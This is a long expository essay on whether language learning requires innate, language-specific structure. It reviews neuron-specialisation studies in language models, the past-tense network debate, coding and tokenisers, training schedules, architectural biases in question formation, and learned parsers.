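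Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suspect that the method instead finds unusually active neurons. Some neurons are up to twenty times as active as others in the same layer, and disturbing them can make a model break down. A search for large differences in activity is likely to pick out these neurons, while a random sample would mostly miss them. AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves report that a model without its language units cannot understand any instructions, and so cannot do any task given in words. Damaging machinery that the whole model depends on would have the same effect as damaging a language part.

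Hanna and colleagues used a stricter method. For each of ten tasks, they looked for a small set of connections that could reproduce at least 85% of a model's performance. Half the tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half concerned its use, such as naming a country's capital. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. Across five models, the median overlap was 0.15 for two tasks of form and 0.11 for one task of form and one of use, which is little evidence of a single grammar component. But connections that were enough for one task of form worked better on other tasks of form than on tasks of use, so tasks of form may share mechanisms that can't be detected by counting shared connections.

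Models also differ in how much their performance depends on particular units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, disabled the 1% of units that responded most consistently to a given grammatical pattern. Performance fell by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% when random units were disabled, but the average drop for individual models ranged from less than 1% to 21%.

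The strongest evidence so far comes from larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models with 24 to 123 billion weights 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task used pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "the key", followed by "is", and "the keys", followed by "are". The researchers estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two prompts by how sensitive the model's answer was to that neuron.

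The researchers compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different areas shared 3.0%. They then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on the other prompt of the pair, and measured how much accuracy fell on the remaining tasks.

| Neurons disrupted | Fall on other tasks in the same area | Fall on tasks in other areas |
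|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This largely answers the worry about general damage, because models with disrupted language neurons made grammatical mistakes but could still reason. The result probably differs from AlKhamissi and colleagues' because the two studies chose neurons differently. Paired prompts pick out neurons that carry one distinction, such as singular versus plural, and a model can lose that distinction and still understand a question. Han and colleagues therefore found a component that handles some aspects of grammar and word meaning, not everything involved in understanding a sentence.

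Training seems to cause much of the division. GPT-2, a much weaker transformer that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. If the transformer architecture were enough to produce these finer divisions, GPT-2 should have had them too. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. When the same neurons serve two purposes, a change that improves one can spoil the other. Brains might instead specialise to save energy, but that would not explain specialisation in a language model, because training doesn't penalise it for using more neurons.

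AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, found a similar division in a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue. The same general rule governed the layout of the whole sheet, but separate regions developed for language, demanding mathematics and reasoning about other minds. The language region was the most distinct. Its responses to its preferred material exceeded its responses to the comparison material by 1.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for the mathematics region and 0.15 for the region for other minds.

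These experiments undermine a common argument for innate modules. Some people with damage to the brain's language areas lose much of their language but can still do arithmetic. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues complain that researchers regularly treat such cases as support for nativism. The cases are good evidence that adults have separate parts for language and arithmetic, but general training has now produced similar divisions in machines, so they are poor evidence that newborns have those parts too.

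Nativists can answer, as they do to any existence proof, that this shows only what is possible, and that children may still start with a specialised part that experience merely refines. The answer is fair, but nativists then need another reason to think that children start out specialised, and many look for one in evolution.

### Whether genes could keep up with language

Chater and Christiansen (2010), in *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution*, accept that specialised mechanisms may have evolved for vision and the control of movement, but consider this highly implausible for language. They argue against a universal grammar whose principles are arbitrary, meaning that other principles would serve communication equally well. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom had compared such principles to the protocols that computers use to communicate, where any protocol will do if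 all the computers use the same one. Natural selection could then favour children born with the right protocol.

Chater and Christiansen see three problems with this. As human populations spread out and their languages diverged, each population should have adapted to its own languages, but a child from anywhere seems able to learn any language equally well. Selection also fits a species to its actual surroundings, so it should have fixed the superficial details of particular languages, not the abstract principles that linguists propose. Finally, languages change much faster than genes, so genes would struggle to adapt to them. In computer simulations, arbitrary principles did not become genetically fixed even when the language changed fairly slowly.

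A nativist might reply that the abstract principles never changed, because all languages have always shared them. But then something must have caused languages to share these principles before genes adapted to them, and that cause might still be enough to explain why languages share them today.

Another reply is that universal grammar arose by accident. Chater and Christiansen consider the chance of a complex, working new system arising this way infinitesimal. Their objection has less force against Chomsky's later theory, which reduces universal grammar to little more than an operation that combines two items into one. A universal grammar this small could more plausibly have arisen by accident, but it would also give children less help in learning a language.

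Their own explanation for the fit between languages and learners is that languages adapted to people. Forms that are hard to learn or use die out, and those that survive suit the biases learners already have, including limits on memory and the way people think. This would make the child's task easier. A child learning whether a nod means "yes" only has to do what others do, whereas one learning to catch a ball has to get the physics right. If earlier generations tended to guess the main-clause rule for questions, the language will have that rule, and a child with the same tendencies will guess correctly.

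This is a good reason not to infer a universal grammar from children's ability to guess well. It also creates a puzzle for anyone using current networks as evidence. If general biases shaped language, a learner with those biases should find language's rules easy, yet small transformers struggle with question formation. Either the biases that shaped the rule for forming questions are not general, or they are general among people and these networks lack them.

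The argument from rapid change is also compatible with some innate structure that evolved for language. Chater and Christiansen allow for adaptations to features that stay the same across languages, such as the need to produce speech, remember more and work out what a speaker means. Kirby mentions a possible example called mutual exclusivity, a child's tendency to assume that an object has only one name. A child who knows the word "cup" and hears "whisk" will look for something other than the cup. This bias helps with almost any vocabulary, so changes in particular languages would not have stopped it from evolving. Kirby finds it plausible that the bias came from adaptations specific to communication. If he is right, it is innate and evolved for communication, but it would not help children choose between two rules for forming questions.

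## Structure supplied by the coding of inputs and outputs

Designers can present a problem in a form that helps a learner, without changing the learner's architecture or learning rule. Kirsh closes his discussion of networks with a puzzle that shows how much difference this can make. An eight-by-eight board of plain squares is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62?

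Trial and error could take a very long time. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover the complete board, and someone who has failed with thousands of arrangements on the cut board can't be sure that the next one will fail too. Colouring the squares black and white like a chessboard shows that every arrangement must fail. The two missing corners lie on the same diagonal, so they have the same colour. If they are black, 30 black squares and 32 white ones remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so thirty dominoes would use up the black squares and leave two white ones, which a single domino cannot cover.

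The colours were not part of the problem, and no record of attempted coverings would contain them. Most other colourings would not have helped. If someone paints alternate columns black and white, the missing corners have different colours, 31 squares of each colour remain, and the puzzle is as hard as before. Kirsh concludes that choosing the right structure to add takes insight. He suspects that learning a grammar also depends on recoding the input in the right way, but he offers the board only as an illustration and has no reason to think language is especially like it.

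Feature engineering means designing by hand the form in which a learner receives data. It can weaken an existence proof, because designers who already know the answer may build part of it into the encoding. This raises the probability q that the learner contains structure nobody has noticed. The best-known dispute about this concerns a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs.

### Coding the word "came"

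Children learning English tend to use a few past tenses such as "came" and "went" correctly at first. Later they start to say "comed" and "goed" as well, and it takes them several years to stop. Many psychologists thought these mistakes showed that children had learned a rule, since adults don't say "goed". Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a network that went through similar stages without containing any explicit rule.

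The network received the sounds of a verb's basic form and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. Its input was an unordered set of units, each on or off. With one unit for each sound, "pit" and "tip" would have turned on the same units. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore divided every word into overlapping groups of three sounds, using # for the edge of the word. "Came" consists of k, a long a and m, so it becomes #ka, kam and am#.

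These groups preserve enough of the order, but there are more than 40,000 of them, so a network with an input and an output unit for each would need about two billion connections. They are also too specific, because nothing the network learned about "kam" would carry over to "gap". The designers solved both problems by describing each sound with four properties.

| Property | k | Long a | m |
|---|---|---|---|
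| Type of sound | Interrupted consonant | Vowel | Interrupted consonant |
| Manner (for vowels, height) | Stop | Low | Nasal |
| Place in the mouth | Back | Front | Front |
| Voicing (for vowels, length) | Voiceless | Long | Voiced |

Each input unit stands for three properties, one from each sound in the group. The designers kept only the units whose first and last properties came from the same row of the table, plus some for the edges of words. The first and last properties can come from any one of the four rows, and the middle one can be any of the vowel's four properties, so "kam" turns on 4 × 4 = 16 units. One of them stands for "back sound, vowel, front sound", which "gape" also turns on. The whole word "came" turns on at most 48 of the network's 460 input units.

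Finally, the designers blurred the code to make the network generalise faster. Whenever a unit came on, they also turned on most of the units that shared its middle property and one of its two outer properties. They chose these extra units at random, but used the same ones each time a given group of sounds appeared.

The output had 460 units of the same kind. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, giving 211,600 connections, all with a starting weight of zero. Training changed only these weights and a threshold for each output unit. The program that coded the verbs and the program that turned the output units back into sounds were both fixed.

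The learning rule was simpler than backpropagation because there were no units between input and output. Each output unit added up the weights from the active input units, and the further the total exceeded the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit was to come on. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, the training program added 1 to each weight from an active input and lowered the threshold by 1. If a unit came on when it should have been off, the program did the reverse.

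### From ten verbs to 420

Training began with ten passes through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and the network did well on them. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and trained the network on the whole list for 190 passes. Its performance on the common irregular verbs fell at first, and for about twenty passes its output matched forms like "comed" better than the correct ones. Performance then recovered slowly, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

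Changes in the weights explain this. At first the network learned each verb as a separate case and had little to generalise from. The many regular verbs that followed strengthened every connection that led to the regular ending, and this outweighed what the network had learned about "come". Once it made few mistakes on regular verbs, most of the remaining corrections came from the exceptions, and the weights gradually adjusted to fit them.

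The network also resembled preschool children in that it often left a verb unchanged if the verb already ended in t or d, as "hit" does, even when this was wrong.

Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training data. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was its only strong response, and for another 12 it was one of two or more. None of the network's strong responses used the wrong version of the regular ending, such as a d sound where English has a t. It even produced "clung" for "cling" and "wept" for "weep", alongside "clinged" and "weeped". Some of its mistakes were less like a child's. It produced "squawked" for "squat" and "membled" for "mail", and it had no strong response for six verbs, including "jump". Rumelhart and McClelland point out that children are not perfect either. In a 1958 experiment by Jean Berko, children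 in kindergarten and first grade gave invented verbs a regular past tense only 51% of the time.

### What the code already contained

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), call the coding of the data "the crucial step", because no learner can find a pattern that its input leaves out. The regular English past-tense ending, for example, is a t sound in "walked", a d sound in "jogged" and a separate syllable in "patted". Verbs that end in t or d take the separate syllable. Other verbs take the t sound if their last sound is voiceless, like k, and the d sound if it is voiced, like g. Speakers extend this pattern even to sounds that English lacks, so someone who pronounces "Bach" in the German way and turns it into a verb will say "Bacht".

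To generalise like this, a learner must represent voicing, and the network's input already encoded it. When a verb ended in a voiceless consonant, a particular set of units came on, including one for "vowel, voiceless sound, end of word". The network had to learn that a t sound goes with these units, but it didn't have to discover that voicing matters.

Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever made this objection in 1988 in *The Relation Between Linguistic Structure and Associative Theories of Language Learning*. They called such features of a model TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes". According to Pater's *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60* (2018), they argued that the choice of standard phonological properties and the way the units combined them essentially built a rule-based solution into the network.

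The blurring is a good example. Sounds usually affect their immediate neighbours, so an ending may depend on a verb's last sound but not on the one before it. Blurring changed only the outer properties of a group, which helped the network treat the middle sound as a unit in its own right. Pinker and Prince say that connectionist theory did not require this selective blurring, and that it was an outside addition that pushed the model in roughly the right direction.

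But they also show that the code suited language badly in other ways, so it is hard to describe as a disguised grammar. "Slit" and "silt" have no groups of three sounds in common, though people hear them as similar. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight, which contain the same groups, so the code represents them identically. A rule that reverses every word, turning "pit" into "tip", would be as easy for the network as leaving words unchanged, yet no known language has one. And because the code describes only sounds, "ring" and "wring" are the same input, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". So although the code contained some linguistic generalisations, it obscured others, and it lacks the lawlike match with possible human languages that Kirsh considered the best sign of knowledge about language.

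### Matched pairs and a sudden influx

The way the designers set up the task also helped the network. Every training example paired a verb with its past tense, so the network was given the link between "go" and "went", which children have to work out for themselves. Pinker and Prince mention a boy called Adam, who in one set of recordings said "fell down" ten times without ever saying "fall" or "falling". They suggest that children may start making mistakes like "goed" when they begin to match past tenses with their verbs.

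Rumelhart and McClelland attributed the errors to the change in vocabulary. Only 20% of the first ten verbs were regular, compared with 80% of the full list, and the errors began as soon as training moved to the full list. They admitted that they had exaggerated the change, but argued that a child's vocabulary also grows very quickly at some point and that most of the new verbs would be regular. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of children's speech and found that the share of regular verbs stayed close to half at every stage, including when the children began to overuse the regular ending. In the speech one of these children heard, irregular verb forms outnumbered regular ones three to one.

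Plural nouns are further evidence against the explanation. Nearly all English plurals are regular, so a child never goes through a period in which irregular ones dominate. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots". This is a serious problem for the network as an account of why children's errors begin when they do, but it matters less for the claim that a network can learn the regular ending and its exceptions together.

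### The connectionist reply

Rumelhart and McClelland claimed only that their code was sufficient for the past tenses of about 500 common English verbs, and that its general principles were important. Later connectionists replaced the code. Pater describes models that marked each sound's position in the word, others that processed a word one sound at a time, and one by David Touretzky and Deirdre Wheeler that could not represent reversals. He adds that connection ​designers are free to use the representations that linguists have developed. He takes the past-tense network to show that simple learning works well when combined with such representations.

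This is a reasonable defence of connectionism, but it gives up some of the case against nativism. If networks succeed because they use what linguists have discovered, a nativist can say that children are born with the same representations. Berent and Marcus, in *No integration without structured representations*, reject Pater's compromise from the other side, arguing that most connectionist models still lack the essential ability to apply an operation to every member of a category, regardless of how familiar that member is. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), who are connectionists, looked back after 25 years and thought it unclear who had won, but clear that the network's main ideas had spread through the study of language and drawn attention to language's statistical structure.

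The objection about coding is strong only if the code contains the generalisation the learner is supposed to find and the only reason to choose that code is that it helps with language. The voicing property meets the first condition but probably not the second. In 1975 Patricia Kuhl and James Miller trained chinchillas to respond differently to clear examples of "da" and "ta", then played them sounds in between. The animals divided these sounds at about the same point as English speakers. An innate sensitivity to voicing could therefore come from the way mammals hear, and a designer who gives it to a network is not assuming a universal grammar. It is harder to find a reason for the selective blurring other than that it helps with language.

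### Word classes supplied and word classes found

Networks that learn about sentences raise the same issue. Ramsey and Stich describe PARSNIP, a network by Stephen Hanson and Judy Kegl that learned to reproduce sentences taken from real English text. This is hard because the information has to pass through a smaller number of units in the middle of the network. After training, PARSNIP could reproduce 1,000 new sentences, fill in missing parts and recognise sentence patterns it had never seen. Much like people, it could handle one clause nested inside another but failed with several.

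PARSNIP's input sentences came with a label for the class of each word, such as noun or verb, and its output consisted of these labels. Hanson and Kegl argued that PARSNIP and a child face similar tasks because both must find general rules from examples of natural sentences alone, but children don't hear these labels. Nativists think that telling an auxiliary from an ordinary verb is one of the hard parts of learning English, and PARSNIP's designers had already done this for it. Its results are therefore evidence about what someone could learn after mastering the word classes.

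In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman built much less structure into the coding. His recurrent network read one word at a time and tried to predict the next, using its own previous activity as a memory of the words so far. Each of the 29 words in its vocabulary had its own input unit, so the code for "boy" was no more like the code for "girl" than like the code for "eat". The training text was 10,000 sentences of two or three words.

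The next word in such a text is rarely certain, but some kinds of word are much more likely than others. After training, Elman compared the patterns of internal activity that the words produced. The patterns for nouns were similar to one another, as were those for verbs. Among the nouns, living things were separate from objects, and people from animals. He then replaced "man" throughout the text with "zog", a word the network had never received. Without further training, the pattern for "zog" was related to those for other words in much the same way as the pattern for "man" had been, because the surrounding words were the same.

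These classes were in the text, not the code, because Elman had generated the text from templates that specified, for example, that only certain nouns could be the subject of "eat". Real speech is much messier, but children also hear regularities in word order, which are what a learner is supposed to use. Elman's result is therefore better evidence than PARSNIP's that a general learner can acquire word classes, although he used a tiny artificial language. His code did supply the division of speech into words, which infants have to find for themselves.

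### "Ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo"

A drawback of arbitrary codes became clear in a dispute about infants. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), Gary Marcus and colleagues played infants two minutes of three-syllable sequences. Some infants heard sequences like "ga ti ga", in which the last syllable repeats the first, and others heard sequences like "ga ti ti", in which it repeats the second. All of them then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants paid more attention to the pattern they had not heard before, so they must have noticed something about the familiar pattern that did not depend on particular syllables.

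A network with Elman's kind of code has no obvious way to apply what it learned about "ga" to "wo" and "fe", because those syllables have their own input and output units, and training has never adjusted the relevant weights on those units. Marcus concluded that infants have a capacity for abstract rules whose variables can stand for any syllable.

Connectionists replied with networks that succeeded, and most of the argument then concerned what their designers had added. Mark Seidenberg and Elman first trained a network on many other syllables, with a signal indicating whether each syllable matched the previous one. The network could then distinguish the two patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that whoever supplied the signal was already applying a rule that compares any two syllables. Michiro Negishi instead described each syllable with continuous quantities, such as how high in the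 mouth the speaker makes the vowel, so that a single unit could carry the value for any vowel, including new ones. Marcus replied that such a unit is a variable.

Berent and Marcus explain that such disputes are hard to settle by testing a network on new items, because how new an item is depends on the code. Suppose a network learns to double a syllable from two examples, "ba" to "baba" and "ta" to "tata", and is then tested on "pa". The p is entirely new if each consonant has its own unit, but not if the code represents consonants by their properties, because the training examples include a consonant made with the lips in "ba" and a voiceless one in "ta". The consonant at the end of the German "Bach" would be new in either code, since it is made further back in the mouth and without stopping the air. A network's success with "pa" may therefore show only that its designers chose a helpful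 code.

Marcus has the stronger argument about what the networks needed, because the successful ones were given a general way to compare syllables. But this supports a much weaker claim than linguistic nativism. Berent and Marcus themselves say that an innate capacity to use variables does not imply that categories such as "noun" are innate. In *Dog Is a Dog Is a Dog* (2007), Jenny Saffran and colleagues found that seven-month-olds could also learn these patterns from pictures of dogs. If infants are born with a sense of "same as before", it seems to be useful well beyond language, and building it into a network assumes nothing specific to language.

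### Removing the hand-made properties

Designers can answer the objection about coding most directly by removing the suspect part and retraining the network. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell did this for the past tense in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). Their encoder-decoder used one recurrent network to read the verb sound by sound and another to write out the past tense, using the input at each step. Each sound was an arbitrary symbol, so the network began with no information about voicing or where in the mouth a sound is made. The coding did not group sounds in threes or use blurring.

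Kirov and Cotterell trained the network on most of a list of about 4,000 English verbs and tested it on the rest. It learned nearly all the training verbs, including the irregular ones, and correctly formed the past tense of about 99% of new regular verbs. It got fewer than a third of new irregular verbs right, but a person who had never heard "went" could not work it out from "go" either. During training, its output for some irregular verbs alternated between correct and regularised forms, even though the list of verbs never changed.

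This largely answers Lachter and Bever's objection for the regular ending. The network learned from the verbs alone that p, k and s are all followed by a t sound. It was still given verbs paired with their past tenses, both already divided into separate sounds. It also could not have passed the "Bach" test, because it would have learned nothing about the symbol for a sound that never occurred in training. People pass that test, so they probably represent something like voicing, wherever it comes from.

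A network that learns the correct forms may still not generalise as people do. Kirov and Cotterell found that their network matched people's judgements of invented verbs reasonably well. In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same network many times from different random starting weights and found that the match varied considerably between runs. When they treated each run as one participant and combined the results, the network matched people's judgements less well than an older rule-based model did. The network can produce past tenses without the hand-made code, but there is much less support for the claim that people produce them in the same way.

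In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a much larger model, the language model GPT-J, preferred to turn invented adjectives into nouns with "-ness" or "-ity". For adjective endings that nearly always take the same suffix, such as "-ish", a rule-based model and a model based on similarity to known words predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. For endings that vary, such as "-ive", the similarity-based model predicted them better. This result is close to what Rumelhart and McClelland proposed for past tenses, although nobody had given GPT-J phonetic properties.

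### Tokens

For GPT-J and most other current language models, a separate program called a tokeniser codes the text before training. It divides the text into pieces, or tokens, and gives each an arbitrary number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours. Suppose a text consists of "played" six times, "walked" five times, "talked" four times and "walks" three times. The pair "e" and "d" occurs 15 times, more than any other, so "ed" becomes a token. The next two steps join "a", "l" and "k" into "alk".

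The first of these tokens is the regular past-tense ending, and the second is not a meaningful part of English. The tokeniser found both by counting, so the method is general, though what it finds depends on the text. For the language model, however, the tokens are built-in structure, because they are fixed before its training begins. They can also hide structure. A common form such as "walked" is often a single token in a real vocabulary, and its number is no more related to the number for "walk" than to the number for "Tuesday".

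Some tokenisers contain hand-coded knowledge of language. The one that OpenAI released with GPT-2 in 2019 first splits text at spaces and punctuation, and its code lists English endings to separate from the words before them: 's, 't, 're, 've, 'm, 'll and 'd. By Kirsh's standard of explicit reference, this list is plainly language-specific. The spaces help the learner more, because they show where words begin and end, which is the whole problem that PHOCUS had to solve.

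How much this matters depends on what the model is supposed to have learned. A tokeniser that splits text at spaces supplies most word boundaries, so a model that uses it provides no evidence about how infants find words. But the tokeniser doesn't mark which words are auxiliaries or where a clause ends, so a model that learns to move the auxiliary of the main clause did not get that rule from its tokeniser.

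Researchers have also tried removing the tokeniser. In *Small Language Models Also Work with Small Vocabularies* (2025), Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues trained small models on BabyLM text, some on single letters and others on single speech sounds. Both kinds did well on standard tests of grammar, and the speech-sound models almost matched the letter models. In *Subword Models Struggle with Word Learning, but Surprisal Hides It* (2025), Bunzeck and Sina Zarrieß found that models trained on letters were better than models trained on tokens at telling real words from invented ones. The letter models also learned words before grammar, whereas the token models learned both at the same time. These differences make the tokeniser a disadvantage in models of how children learn language.

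Grammatical ability does not seem to depend on tokens at a larger scale either, although tokens save computation. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu described a model that reads raw bytes, the numbers in which computers store text, and learns how to group them as part of its ordinary training. The model did better than a comparable transformer with a standard tokeniser.

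An alphabet is also a code. It divides continuous sound into a few dozen repeatable units and leaves out the speaker's voice, speed and mood. In *BabySLM* (2023), Marvin Lavechin and colleagues found that models trained on text did much better than models trained on speech. Replacing letters with sound therefore greatly reduces what current learners achieve. Infants have to start from sound, with some help from abilities that chinchillas share. It is still unclear whether the rest of what they need to turn sound into something like letters is specific to language.

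## Structure supplied by architecture, training schedule and priors

A designer who codes every word as an arbitrary symbol still has to choose the number of units in the network, how they connect, their starting weights and which sentences come first. *Rethinking innateness* sorts such choices, and their counterparts in the brain, into three levels: representations, architecture and timing.

### What counts as innate knowledge

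The level of representations is the fine pattern of connections between neurons in a brain, or the weights in a network. A newborn whose connections already encoded a rule of grammar would have innate structure at this level. Architecture covers the properties of individual units, their arrangement within a region, and how regions connect to each other and to the rest of the body. Timing covers the order of development, such as whether one region matures before another.

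The book counts only the first level as innate knowledge, because it identifies knowledge with patterns of connections. Architecture and timing may still make a child very likely to acquire particular knowledge. In the book's model of imprinting, for example, by which a chick learns to recognise one object, one part supplies a crude bias and another does the learning, so the chick ends up with detailed knowledge that neither part had at the start.

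This definition is clear, and the book invites critics to propose an equally precise alternative, but it does not answer linguistic nativists. Suppose children had an architecture that led them to the main-clause rule for questions whatever ordinary speech they heard, and was useful for nothing else. By the book's definition, they would have no innate knowledge of grammar, but they would still have innate structure specific to language, which is all that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is meant to establish.

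Hahn (1999), in *Language acquisition also needs non-connectionist models*, accepts much of the book's vision and does not dispute its definition, but she criticizes its evidence. She argues that researchers should repeat a simulation with different starting weights, numbers of units, codings, training procedures and architectures, and compare networks with other kinds of model, because otherwise they cannot tell which features produced the result. She also points out that a theory without innate representations has to rely more on structure in the language itself, so it needs large samples of real language, which networks at the time often could not handle. Three of the book's authors replied that they had never claimed networks were the only suitable tool.

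### Starting small

The best-known experiment on timing is in Jeffrey Elman's *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993). He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language with relative clauses, as in "Boys who chase the dog see girls". To predict "see" and not "sees", the network has to keep track of "boys" until the relative clause ends. When Elman trained it on the full range of sentences from the start, it failed to learn the language.

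He then tried two changes, and the network learned the language with either one. In the first, the network started with 10,000 simple sentences, and the proportion of complex sentences then rose in stages to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%. In the second, the network received the full range of sentences throughout but started with a limited memory. The training program erased the network's record of earlier words after every third or fourth word, and lengthened this interval in stages until it stopped erasing altogether.

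Elman reasoned that a learner with a short memory can find only short patterns, so it begins with word classes and simple agreement, which help it make sense of longer sentences later. The two versions have different implications for innateness. Simple sentences would have to come from the people around a child, whereas a growing memory would be part of the child's own maturation, and therefore innate, but useful well beyond language.

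Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported the opposite result in 1997 and, more fully, in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence* (1999). They used essentially the same type of network and a similar language, but restricted which nouns could go with which verbs, based on meaning. Their networks did not need to start small. As they made the language more like English by adding restrictions, networks that began with simple sentences fell behind those that received the full range from the start. Limiting the networks' memory did not help either.

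In the same journal discussion as Hahn's article, Fernand Gobet treats this as a failure to replicate a result that *Rethinking innateness* relies on heavily. Kim Plunkett, Elman and Elizabeth Bates reply that the simulations differed in several ways, some of which made the task easier, so starting small gave no further benefit. They also say that other researchers had found that starting small helped with languages that have long-distance dependencies.

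Both results can be correct, because meaning gives a network another way to connect distant words. If only dogs bark, "barks" is a likely continuation of "The dog who the boys chase" even for a network that has not yet mastered agreement. Elman showed that a training schedule can help a particular network learn a particular language that it otherwise fails to learn. Rohde and Plaut showed that this gives no reason to think learners in general need such a schedule. Their language was also closer to a child's situation, because real sentences have meanings. The conflict also supports Hahn's advice, since a single simulation could not have shown that the benefit depended on the language.

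### Which networks choose the main-clause rule

Architecture matters most directly when a network's training data fit two rules equally well. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on examples of English question formation that fit both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule, then tested them on sentences that distinguish the two, such as "The man who is tall is in the room".

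A second task tested whether any preference for one rule over the other was general. The networks had to put sentences such as "The dogs near the cat barked" into the present tense. A network that follows the structure of the sentence will choose "bark", to agree with "dogs", while one that follows word order might choose "barks", to agree with the nearest noun, "cat". Again, the training examples fitted both rules.

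Every architectural feature that the researchers varied affected how the networks generalised, including features with no obvious connection to sentence structure. For example, LSTMs and GRUs, which are recurrent networks that differ slightly in how they retain information, had clearly different biases. Only a tree-structured design consistently favoured structural rules on both tasks. In this design, the network combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases instead of working from left to right.

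McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network needs syntactic structure in its architecture to generalise as people do. This would seriously weaken an existence proof for domain-general learning, because a network that needs a tree for each sentence is given much of the structure it is supposed to learn. They also found that the choice between an LSTM and a GRU affects which grammatical rule a network adopts. This is as much of a problem for judging a network's generality by its design, because a designer would not think of that choice as a decision about grammar.

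Research on transformers has since weakened the conclusion that trees are necessary, although early evidence seemed to support it. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Jackson Petty and Robert Frank found that transformers trained to convert one sentence into another tended to follow word-order rules even more strongly than recurrent networks did. But in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Shikhar Murty and colleagues kept training transformers long after they had stopped improving on familiar types of sentence, and many eventually switched to the structural rule. Transformers of medium depth did so more reliably than very shallow or very deep ones.

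Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2025) that the training objective also affects whether a transformer generalises structurally. In tests on five artificial datasets, transformers that had to produce only the answer, such as the question that matches a statement, often failed to do so. Transformers with the same architecture that had to predict every word, including those of the original statement, consistently succeeded. Predicting the statement as well favoured learning how statements are put together.

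The researchers also removed parts of the trained networks and found that one network could contain both a part that followed the structural rule and a part that followed word order. Transformers tended to generalise structurally when a grammar with nested phrases was the simplest explanation of the dataset. This tendency therefore seems to come from a combination of the task, the data and a general bias towards simplicity.

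This is good evidence that a network can learn structural rules without built-in trees. It is weaker evidence about children, because the sentences came from small, tidy grammars rather than real speech. Murty's networks also needed extremely long training, and designers choose how long to train a network.

### What two parsers assumed

Computational linguists have also built systems that learn to parse, which means dividing sentences into phrases and smaller phrases. Lappin and Shieber use two families of parsers as evidence that weak assumptions can go a long way. The researchers who built them compared their output with trees that linguists had drawn for newspaper text. If P is the proportion of a parser's phrases that are correct and R is the proportion of the correct phrases that it finds, its score is

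F = 2PR / (P + R).

The parsers that Michael Collins described in 1999 learned from sentences paired with their correct trees. Such parsers usually start from a grammar that gives each kind of phrase a probability of dividing in each possible way. For example, a verb phrase might consist of a verb and a noun phrase 30% of the time. This assumes that the way a phrase divides depends only on its type, and parsers that assume this score a little over 70%.

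Collins made the probabilities depend on words as well. Every phrase has a head, its central word, such as "chased" in "chased the cat". A parser that uses the head can learn that "chased" usually has an object and "slept" does not. But this creates far too many probabilities to estimate, since most combinations of words never occur in the training text. Collins therefore assumed that each other part of a phrase depends only on the head, the type of phrase, and whether the part comes before or after the head. With these assumptions, the score rose to about 88%.

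Dan Klein and Christopher Manning's parsers learned without example trees. Their 2002 system received only the class of each word, such as noun or verb. Klein and Manning built in the assumptions that every phrase has exactly two parts, that phrases never partly overlap, and that word sequences found in similar surroundings are likely to be phrases of the same kind. The system scored 71% against linguists' trees. The maximum score was 87%, because those trees often divide a phrase into more than two parts. In 2004 Klein and Manning added a second model, which learned which words depend on which heads, and the combined system scored 77.6%. It still scored 72.9% when another program had worked out the word classes from unlabelled text.

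| | Collins (1999) | Klein and Manning (2004, combined) |
|---|---|---|
| Information supplied with each sentence | The correct tree | The class of each word |
| Assumed shape of trees | Nested phrases | Nested phrases, each with two parts |
| Assumed relations between words | Heads determine what else a phrase contains | Heads determine which words depend on them, and similar surroundings indicate similar phrases |
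| Score | 88% | 77.6% |

Lappin and Shieber are right that these assumptions fall far short of a detailed universal grammar. For example, some theories include an innate switch that determines whether a head comes before or after its object. Collins's model has no such switch and learns the order from examples. Its assumptions also mainly affect how probable different analyses are, while a universal grammar usually rules some out.

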